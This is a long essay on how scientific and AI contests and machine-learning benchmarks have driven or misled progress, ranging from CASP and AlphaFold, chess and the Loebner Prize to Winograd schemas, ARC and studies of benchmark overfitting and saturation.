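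Many of the proteins in CASP resemble one whose shape is already known, so a team can start from that shape. The harder proteins have no such relative. After some progress in the early rounds, the best team's typical score on these harder proteins stayed at about 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. A score of 40 often means that the overall shape is wrong.

The teams were making some progress that the score barely showed. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution, because a change in one is often harmful unless the other changes to fit. Biologists can look for such pairs by comparing the same protein in thousands of species. The best predictions of which amino acids touch were right about 27% of the time in 2014 and about 47% in 2016, but the teams could not yet turn this improvement into much better predictions of the protein's shape.

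In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI company, entered a program called AlphaFold. It used a neural network to predict how far apart each pair of amino acids would be, then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. It got the overall shape about right for 24 of the 43 hardest test pieces, while the next best team managed 14. Its typical score on hard proteins was close to 60.

DeepMind then rebuilt the program so that a single network learned to produce the shape directly. In 2020 the new AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 over all proteins and 87 on the hardest ones. Half of its predictions had a typical main-chain error of less than about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors that year, had spent about ten years trying to work out the shape of one protein from his laboratory's X-ray measurements, a task that took half an hour with AlphaFold's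 prediction as a guide.

Lupas's result is stronger evidence than the score because it shows that the prediction was useful for work a biologist needed to do. DeepMind later released the program and predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, whose group had been among the strongest in CASP for years.

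### What CASP left unmeasured

The protein structure contest scores predictions of one final shape, not of how the chain folds into it. Many biophysicists had considered the folding process the central problem, and AlphaFold explains little about it. Their position is similar to that of mathematicians who, given a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would still want to know why it was true.

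Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, and parts of some have no fixed shape at all. CASP could only set problems for which experimenters had an answer, so it favored proteins whose shapes were stable enough to measure. A high score does not show that a program can predict the effect of a mutation or how tightly a drug will bind. In 2020, most of the work of developing new medicines still remained to be done.

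The organizers declared in 2020 that the problem was largely solved for single protein chains, so from 2022 they gave more weight to groups of proteins that bind together, to RNA, which also folds, and to small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but most of the leading teams built on AlphaFold. Predictions for groups of proteins improved a great deal. For RNA, experts using older methods beat the neural networks, and RNA remained hard in the 2024 round. In 2025 the organizers warned that the contest might end because its grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

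CASP remained useful after its best entrants had mastered the original test because its organizers had a list of things biologists still couldn't do. The drawback is that scores from different periods now measure different tasks, so they can't be combined into a single trend from 1994 to the present.

### Which features did the work

| | Hidden or physical test | Repetition | Distance from the state of the art | Closeness of test to use |
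|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's races | Physical, on a secret route | Three in under four years | Far in 2004, within reach in 2005 | Good for desert roads, partial for cities |
| CASP | Hidden measurements | Every two years | From easy proteins to very hard ones | Very good for single shapes |
| Strategic Computing's vehicle | Physical, on a familiar road | Scheduled demonstrations | Far | Poor |
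| Robotics Challenge | Physical, with one surprise task | Three stages in two years | Far | Fair |

The secret route and the unpublished measurements removed the easiest shortcuts. In the earlier example of a researcher with ten units of effort, shortcuts were worthwhile because they raised the score more than understanding did. Memorizing one desert road would have gained a team nothing in 2005, so Stanley's team had to make the car cope with roads it had never seen. The Autonomous Land Vehicle is the best evidence that a physical test alone is not enough, because a team can still learn one road.

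Repetition probably mattered most in DARPA's case. If the agency had stopped after 2004, the race would have been remembered as an expensive embarrassment. The teams that returned knew what had gone wrong, and newcomers could read about it. But a big prize contest is hard to repeat often. In *Eyes on the Prize*, Tweney quotes Thrun calling the format "entirely unsustainable" as a general way to run research. Stanley cost about $500,000, and Thrun said that sponsors paid because the event was rare and would make headlines. By the fifth race he could not have raised the money. CASP could run for 30 years partly because entering it required little more than researchers' time.

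DARPA set a single finish line, which risked being too far for every team. The single goal worked because the best teams turned out to need only about 19 months' more work to reach it. CASP had no finish line and included proteins of every difficulty, so newcomers could succeed on some of them even in years when nobody could predict the hardest ones. This design also allowed CASP to run for a decade without much progress on those and without anybody having clearly failed.

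How close the results were to practical use seems to explain what happened after the contests better than what happened during them. A biologist can use a predicted protein shape with a score of 90 the same day, but a car that can drive around an empty air base needs another decade of funded work.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another or from luck. These cases are also famous, so statistical studies that compare many prizes give a better idea of what an ordinary prize achieves.

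### Would it have happened anyway?

Cheaper sensors, more data and faster computers are unlikely to explain the improvement from 2004 to 2005, though some people argue that they would have produced these results without any contest. Lasers and processors changed little in the 19 months between the races, and Stanley ran on commercial parts. Some of the improvement came from having more time, since the 2004 teams had only about a year to build their vehicles, but the contest was the reason they spent the following year on the problem too.

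The argument is stronger for driverless taxis. The Autonomous Land Vehicle failed in the 1980s with much weaker computers, and no clever set of rules would have put it on a city street. But Urmson recalls that work on self-driving cars faded after a successful highway demonstration in 1997, even though the technology "worked reasonably well", as research money moved to the military and carmakers turned to driver assistance. Better hardware alone would not have brought people back. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* claims that the races helped create the research community that made driverless fleets nearly certain, but the agency has an obvious interest in saying so, and in 2014 it conceded that the effects are hard to quantify. The races probably brought driverless cars forward by an unknown number of years, by gathering people whom Google could then hire.

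For proteins, data and computing power deserve a larger share of the credit. CASP's rules stayed much the same through both the flat decade and the jumps, so they can't explain why progress sped up when it did. Over that time, biologists sequenced the genes of many more species, and neural networks became far more capable. Even with a good contest, AlphaFold could not have been trained without the roughly 170,000 measured shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been filling since 1971.

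But every other team could use the same archive, and DeepMind had many problems to choose from. Hassabis has often said that he looks for problems with a clear measure of success and plenty of data. CASP supplied the measure, so it may have influenced the choice of DeepMind, a rich newcomer, even though it had not helped the existing teams much for years. It also settled whether DeepMind had succeeded. If DeepMind had announced in 2020, without CASP, that it could predict the shapes of proteins, biologists would have remembered the claims of the early 1990s and spent a long time checking.

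## Case histories: tests passed without reaching the goal behind them

DARPA could test a driverless car by having it drive. Nobody has such a direct test for intelligence or understanding, so AI researchers have chosen tasks for which people seem to need intelligence and assumed that machines would need it too. That assumption failed for chess, short typed conversations and questions about pronouns. People still disagree about whether it holds for the colored-grid puzzles known as ARC.

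### Chess

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He liked the game because it has precise rules and a clear goal and seemed neither trivial nor hopeless. Most people also thought that chess required thinking, so Shannon wrote that a solution would force them to either admit that machines might think or narrow what they meant by thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon added the condition that a program should choose good moves for the right reasons, because they wanted to use it to study human thought. Researchers later called chess the *drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments.

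Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, recounts that Shannon described two kinds of chess program. The first examines every line of play to a certain depth, and Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred the second, which picks out a few promising moves, as strong players do, but he worked out only the first kind in detail.

The chess program relies on a procedure called *minimax*. It looks some moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, for example by counting 9 points for a queen and 5 for a rook. Positive scores favor White. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can steer the game to a score of +3 or −5, and after the second, to +1 or 0. Black will choose the lower score each time, so the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, and White plays the second.

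Programmers found minimax easy to write and hard to break, and it played better on every new generation of computers without any new ideas. Because chess already had tournaments and numerical ratings, researchers could show steady progress when other parts of AI had little. A minimax program won the first championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, and researchers then almost completely abandoned the selective approach. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions per second. Meanwhile, psychologists had found that human players rarely think more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognizing patterns.

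John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought tournaments had ruined computer chess as a good model problem. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared the field to genetics if everyone in it had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed methods that programmers had dropped or neglected because computing power could replace them. An early Soviet program, for example, would reject a move that had failed in a similar position unless something relevant had changed, while tournament programs of the 1990s rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide the board into regions and analyze each one. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, but existing programs could no longer search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, so that programmers would need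 better ideas to win.

McCarthy was right that competition had narrowed the field, but he also believed that a program could not play Go well unless it divided the board as people do. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best professionals, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board that way. A successor, AlphaZero, then learned chess by playing against itself. It used a neural network to choose promising moves and beat the strongest conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Kasparov took this as evidence that chess is still a useful laboratory of cognition. IBM had built Deep Blue to beat Kasparov at the same game, but DeepMind wanted a method that would work for several games.

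### The Loebner Prize

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on any subject and in any manner. If the judge cannot tell which is which, the machine counts as intelligent. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theater equipment, funded a prize contest based on the test, which first took place in Boston in 1991.

The organizers knew that no program could pass Turing's test. Shieber (1994), a referee at the contest, describes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* two rules the organizers added to give the programs a chance. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, and judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Equipment failures then cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven.

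Joseph Weintraub won by choosing "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic. That is a style rather than a topic, so even nonsensical replies seemed to fit. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, the program produced a stock line about the weather and turned the judge's sentence into a question. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person. Three judges mistook a woman who talked about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because she seemed to know too much to be a person.

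Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both. The organizers had made the test easier by banning the questions that would have shown the programs' weakness.

The Loebner Prize had to go to someone every year, whereas DARPA could keep its million dollars when no car finished its 2004 race. Shieber imagines a similar yearly prize for human-powered flight in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. Leonardo da Vinci was studying how birds fly, which mattered more in the long run but would not have won him anything. At the second Loebner contest, in 1992, the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub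 won again with the same strategy.

Loebner replied in *why a loebner prize* that he had mainly wanted to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. The contest did teach people something about the test, since letting judges ask about anything was apparently not enough to stop the tricks. The organizers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, but Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, still wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", according to the lecture notes *The problem with the Loebner Prize*.

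Shieber concluded more generally that any behavioral test of intelligence easy enough for the programs of the time would reward tricks. He pointed to DARPA's contests for programs that extract facts from text, where entrants had moved toward simpler methods such as spotting keywords. He wanted a committee to reward promising discoveries instead. But the committee would have had to recognize in 1994 which ideas would matter, and it might well have passed over neural networks.

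### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that was easier to score than Turing's and harder to fool. In 2010 he proposed using pairs of sentences like this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque named such pairs *Winograd schemas* after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his 1972 thesis. A program gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and must identify what the pronoun refers to. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%. People score about 95%. They seem to rely on knowing how objects fit into containers, and nobody could see how a program would succeed without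 such knowledge.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs eventually passed the test. Ernest Davis had written most of the sentences himself, at three pairs an hour. In the only formal contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. The first program to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). The best score on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

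The new programs were language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from enormous amounts of text. Such a model can put "the trophy" and "the suitcase" in place of "it" and compare how probable the two sentences are. Researchers also trained the models on similar questions. One team paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 of these questions.

A program could solve some of the original sentences using common word associations. If a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, a program can choose the roof just because people often write about repairing roofs. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all of these right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, close to the best result of 2018 but far below those of 2019. Yanai Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that the newer models scored significantly lower with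 stricter scoring and corrections for leftover clues and overlap with the training text.

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was natural for people and easy to score, but did not adequately test common sense. Its designers had assumed that a machine would have to solve the problem as people do. They had considered requiring programs to explain their answers, but decided against it because nobody had a clear way to mark the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large collection of small questions of one type can test common sense.

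### ARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a high score on a task is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at the task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it has had. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), therefore uses a new rule for every puzzle.

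Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, and in the second, every area that an outline encloses has turned yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried many combinations of hand-written grid operations. The organizers later found that the entries together had solved 49% of the puzzles, so about half the test could be solved by this kind of search, which involves little learning. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%. The organizers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with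 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%.

By then the designers had changed the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles can be overfitted once developers train on data aimed at it. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions or a stated goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview of six games, each with eight to ten levels. Every level introduced something new, and the number of actions taken broke ties between players who had completed the same number of levels.

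Scores on the games depend heavily on the software around a model. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A "provider adapter" also lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the news site EconoTimes (2026) and the others from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
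|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a larger system around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly on puzzle games. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but OpenAI's model finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they have already tried, so the low scores probably understated what the models could do. The Loebner contest, by contrast, overstated what its entrants could do.

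It is harder to say whether anyone has passed ARC by a shortcut. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-3's games, it tries short series of actions to test guesses about the rules, then keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. This is much like what the designers wanted to see.

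But Chollet's definition also counts earlier practice, and Frieder's entry starts from a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. That model was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize's public *Leaderboard* accounts for the cost of each task but not for what the model had learned beforehand. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, instead trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the first version and 7% of the second. Faisal mentions another small network trained from scratch that reached about 36% on the second version. By Chollet's original standard, then, the old puzzles are still hard. The organizers plan to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

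### Language models reached much of the goal by another route

Machines have since come to hold real conversations and use common sense, which the systems in these cases did not do. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a certain kind of person. Language models now also answer open-ended questions about everyday situations, write software and prove theorems.

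None of the four tests did much to bring this about. Developers trained networks to predict text, partly to improve performance on tasks such as translation, and found that more data and computing improved many abilities at once. Other people developed neural networks while chess programmers refined minimax and Loebner entrants collected evasive replies. A bad test does less damage if part of the field ignores it, much as the simulations of research communities suggested.

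The pronoun test looks better in hindsight than its designers thought. Kocijan and colleagues warned that solving it was "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward common sense. Yet in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88% on the same sentences without training on questions of that type, although its training text probably contained some of the sentences. The rising scores were partly an early sign of a general method and partly a result of training for the test. Researchers could not tell from the score alone how much was due to each.

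In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a human test to a model with attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They ask for evidence of *measurement invariance*, which means that a person and a machine with the same amount of a trait would have the same chance of each score. A person who can answer the suitcase question can usually also pack a suitcase, but in 2019 nobody had shown anything comparable for the programs that scored 90%.

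This objection matters more for some targets than for others. Newell and Simon wanted to explain human thought, so a capable machine that thinks differently from people does not help them much. Chollet wanted machines that learn efficiently, which today's models may not do. But someone who wanted a machine to do intellectual work can measure the work directly, and by that standard language models have made a lot of progress.

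### Judging a test before anyone passes it

In 2012, when programs could barely beat chance on Winograd schemas, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier suggested an easy check. He asked the designers whether passing their test would, by itself, convince them that a program was intelligent. If they would want to see something more, they can try to add it to the test.

People who wait until after a test to say what passing it would mean can easily change their minds. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that after Deep Blue won, many people rushed to explain that it was not really intelligent. A year earlier, he had told his students that such a win was many years away.

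Early entries are better evidence than thought experiments of whether a test can be passed without reaching the goal behind it. Weintraub's program won the first Loebner contest although it could not follow a conversation, the ability the contest was meant to test. Minimax chess programs needed much knowledge of the game only to score positions, and Ensmenger cites some evidence that programs played better the less chess knowledge they contained. The 2020 ARC winner searched through operations that a person had written in advance. In all three cases, anyone who read how the leading entry worked could have seen the problem years before a program reached the top score.

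Who stays away from a contest can also help show whether it serves the goal behind it. Shieber thought that few AI researchers entered the Loebner contest because they knew that winning it would not advance their field. In a February 2011 email to Davis, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a prize for the pronoun test would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for one narrow type of sentence, while people interested in understanding would have no reason to join. By contrast, biologists who had worked on protein shapes for years kept entering CASP.

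Progress that comes mainly from faster computers is a less reliable sign that a field has passed a test without reaching the goal behind it. It was fair to criticize chess programs for relying on faster computers, but the same criticism of language models would have been misleading. Deep Blue could only play chess, while larger language models improved at many tasks their developers had not trained them for.

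The most useful check is probably to give the leading programs a different task that serves the same goal. McCarthy's wide chessboard would have been one such task, and Elazar's stricter version of the pronoun test was another. Researchers can run this check while scores are still low. If the programs that do best on pronouns are no better than the others at planning how to pack a box, the pronoun test is probably not measuring common sense.

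These signs come from tests famous for failing. Kocijan and colleagues list five researchers who correctly predicted trouble with the pronoun test. Nobody seems to have counted the tests that critics doubted in the same way but that turned out well.

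## Publication data and interviews: benchmarks in machine learning

Most organizing problems in machine learning are benchmarks less famous than computer chess or the Loebner Prize. There are thousands of them. Because researchers publish their scores, sociologists can track which benchmarks people used and when. Sociologists can also still interview many of the people who introduced the benchmarks.

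### How speech research got its funding back

In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, gave the US government a polite but discouraging report on machine translation. Three years later Pierce wrote a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate programs that did little or failed for obscure reasons. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) quote him calling such work "an experience, not an experiment". DARPA paid for one more round of speech research in the early 1970s, and then US government funding for both subjects stopped for about ten years.

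In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, proposed a way around Pierce's objection. Every team would work on the same task, and DARPA would test their programs on recordings the teams had never heard, scoring each program by the share of words it transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, but all the teams would have to explain their methods. This was the start of the common task framework, which the protein contest later resembled.

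Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. A group at Carnegie Mellon entered a program built on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states and learns from recordings which sounds each state tends to produce and which state tends to follow. BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won easily. Until then, linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering" (Koch and Peterson 2024, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*).

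The score was crude because it penalized missing "the" as much as missing "not", but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. One speech researcher complained that the tests were like being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon scoring their own programs every hour. Some groups joined the contests without any funding.

### From many methods to one

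Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA managers who introduced these contests, early machine-learning researchers and critics of today's methods. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches to AI.

They divide the field's history into three eras. From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, a few leading researchers received large grants with few conditions, disagreed about what intelligence was and had no shared way to settle the matter. From 1987 to 2011, benchmarks gave researchers a shared way to judge methods. Accuracy counted most, but reviewers and theorists also cared whether a method was simple, easy to explain and able to learn from little data. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from few examples could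 therefore look good without the top score, and different families of methods were popular at different times.

The third era began with ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs labeled with the objects in them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design closely resembled one from 1989, but its builders trained it on graphics chips, which let them use 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. After that, papers multiplied on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, while the number of papers on other approaches stayed flat.

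Koch and Peterson call the result an *epistemic monoculture*, after the practice of farming a single crop. They think benchmarking helped produce both the field's rapid progress and its narrowness. Quick comparisons let researchers drop slow arguments over theory and follow up whatever worked. But the safest way to publish was then to improve slightly on the current best method. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance", because nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

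The interviews support the claim about narrowness better than the paper counts do. Work on older methods did not shrink in absolute terms, so newcomers may just have chosen deep learning. A method that wins by ten points would attract researchers under almost any system of evaluation. Koch and Peterson also give much of the credit to graphics chips, large datasets and money from companies such as Google and Facebook, so their history does not show how much benchmarks contributed on their own.

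### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured a different kind of narrowing. They used Papers With Code, a public catalog that linked machine-learning papers to datasets, and grouped the papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, dataset *i* has *xᵢ* uses and the average number of uses is *x̄*, the coefficient is

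*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

They multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) because the plain formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same one.

Suppose a task has four datasets, one used 28 times and the others 4 times each. The corrected coefficient is then 0.60, the median for a task by 2020. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 62% of uses to 70%. Concentration grew more slowly in tasks that involve language.

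Many researchers also tested their work on datasets made for other tasks. In half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of papers used borrowed datasets, even though most tasks had more datasets of their own than borrowed ones. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used data created for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution, which gave those institutions a large say in how other researchers framed their problems.

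Some of this concentration is healthy. A shared test is useful only if many people use it, and few organizations can collect millions of labeled photographs or the driving logs of robot cars. The coefficient can also rise when people publish new datasets that hardly anybody adopts, even if nobody abandons an old one. But a researcher may pass over a more suitable dataset because reviewers will recognize the famous one. Bernard Koch said in AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that the data show how exposed the field is to such risks but cannot show whether concentration has distorted progress.

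### Why benchmarks should have failed

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that benchmarks mostly did not fail, though there were good reasons to expect them to. The first reason to expect failure is statistical. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a score shows how well a program will do on new examples of the same kind. The test examples must be a random sample, there must be enough of them, and the program must be independent of them. Machine-learning researchers constantly break the last condition by looking at their scores, keeping whatever worked and trying again on the same test.

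Testing many programs does not by itself make their scores unreliable. With 10,000 test questions, a standard bound puts one program's score within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% probability. If people test a million programs, all fixed in advance, the margin that covers all of them at once with the same probability is still only 3.0 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of programs.

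Test scores become less reliable when people use earlier scores to design later entries. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, about half of them score slightly above 50%. The contestant keeps those, reverses every answer in the others, and then settles each question by majority vote. The combined entry scores about 60% on the test but would still get 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind on public leaderboards in 2015. Something similar can happen without deliberate cheating, since thousands of researchers who keep whatever raises the score are also selecting for luck.

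### Retests of ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether this had happened. They made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested a wide range of existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Anyone relying on the published scores would have badly overestimated the programs' accuracy on pictures collected in nearly the same way.

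However, the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and a gain on an old test usually went with a larger gain on the new one. If researchers had been exploiting quirks of the old tests, the newest programs should have lost the most, since they came after years of trial and error on the same pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder for all the programs.

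Rankings can stay the same after such a change because every program is tested on the same pictures. Harder pictures lower all the scores, and luck in the choice of pictures partly cancels out when the scores are compared. Suppose two programs score 91% and 90% on 10,000 pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.41 points, so the lead would be about two and a half standard errors. But similar programs fail on mostly the same pictures. If one program is right and the other wrong on only 3% of the pictures, the standard error is 0.17 points, and the lead is almost six standard errors.

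Researchers' habits probably also help. They mainly want to know whether a new program beats the best one so far, which reveals much less about the test than a thousand exact scores would. They also usually start from an idea that worked elsewhere. Hardt therefore values benchmarks mainly for their rankings and puts little weight on the scores themselves.

A stable ranking on similar pictures does not guarantee progress toward the target. Simon Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better on 12 other image datasets. In 2023, Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt tested networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On several, networks with higher ImageNet scores did not reliably do better.

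Rankings of language models are also less reliable, because developers choose what to train on and can include material that resembles a test. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer models the same additional training on the kind of task in a benchmark. Much of the newer models' lead over older ones trained with similar computing power then disappeared, so a fair ranking requires models to have had comparable training for the test.

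### When the ranking is wrong

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 survey papers on evaluation across machine learning. It confirms that years of reusing the same test sets caused little or no overfitting on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and more than 100 Kaggle contests. But it also describes many failures that a hidden test set does not prevent.

Unfair comparisons did the most damage. In research on recommending products or films, a well-tuned version of an older method beat all the newer ones. In document search, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural network published through 2019. Researchers had often tuned their own methods carefully and left the older ones with poor settings, so part of the improvement published over the years was not real. Tuning is a shortcut, as in the ten-unit example, because it raises the score without adding much understanding.

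Small differences in scoring can also reverse a ranking. Choices such as whether to ignore capital letters can shift BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, by as much as 1.8 points. On one leaderboard, 0.14 points separated first place from second. Flawed data can inflate results too. About a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, had duplicates in the training set, and removing them lowered accuracy by as much as 14% of its earlier value.

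These failures are compatible with the retests. Recht and colleagues ran the programs themselves, on the same pictures and with the same scoring. ImageNet also attracted so many researchers that many groups had worked hard to improve each serious contender. Rankings are probably less reliable in a small field where each author reruns rivals' methods and has little reason to make them look good.

Low scores also need to be interpreted. In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists invited teams to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the teams did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too small a sample or missing facts about the families.

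### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark can no longer separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error and called the result *R*. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as *R* grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

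That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues treated test size. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on 10,000 questions. With the square root, the test counts as 100 questions, the standard error is 4 points and the index is 0.78, which is high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the index, like ImageNet, is better for ranking than for scoring.

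The index also does not account for how far the top scores are from the maximum. A benchmark on which the top five models all scored about 30% would count as saturated, even though the task remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues emphasize that saturation can be good news if the benchmark was a sound test of an ability that models now have.

About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that hidden test sets delay saturation, but only four of their benchmarks had hidden test sets, too few to support much of a conclusion. They recommend adding new questions regularly, which the protein contest did from the start.

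Scores on recent benchmarks can now rise fast. When Phan and colleagues introduced a test of expert-level academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same announcement.

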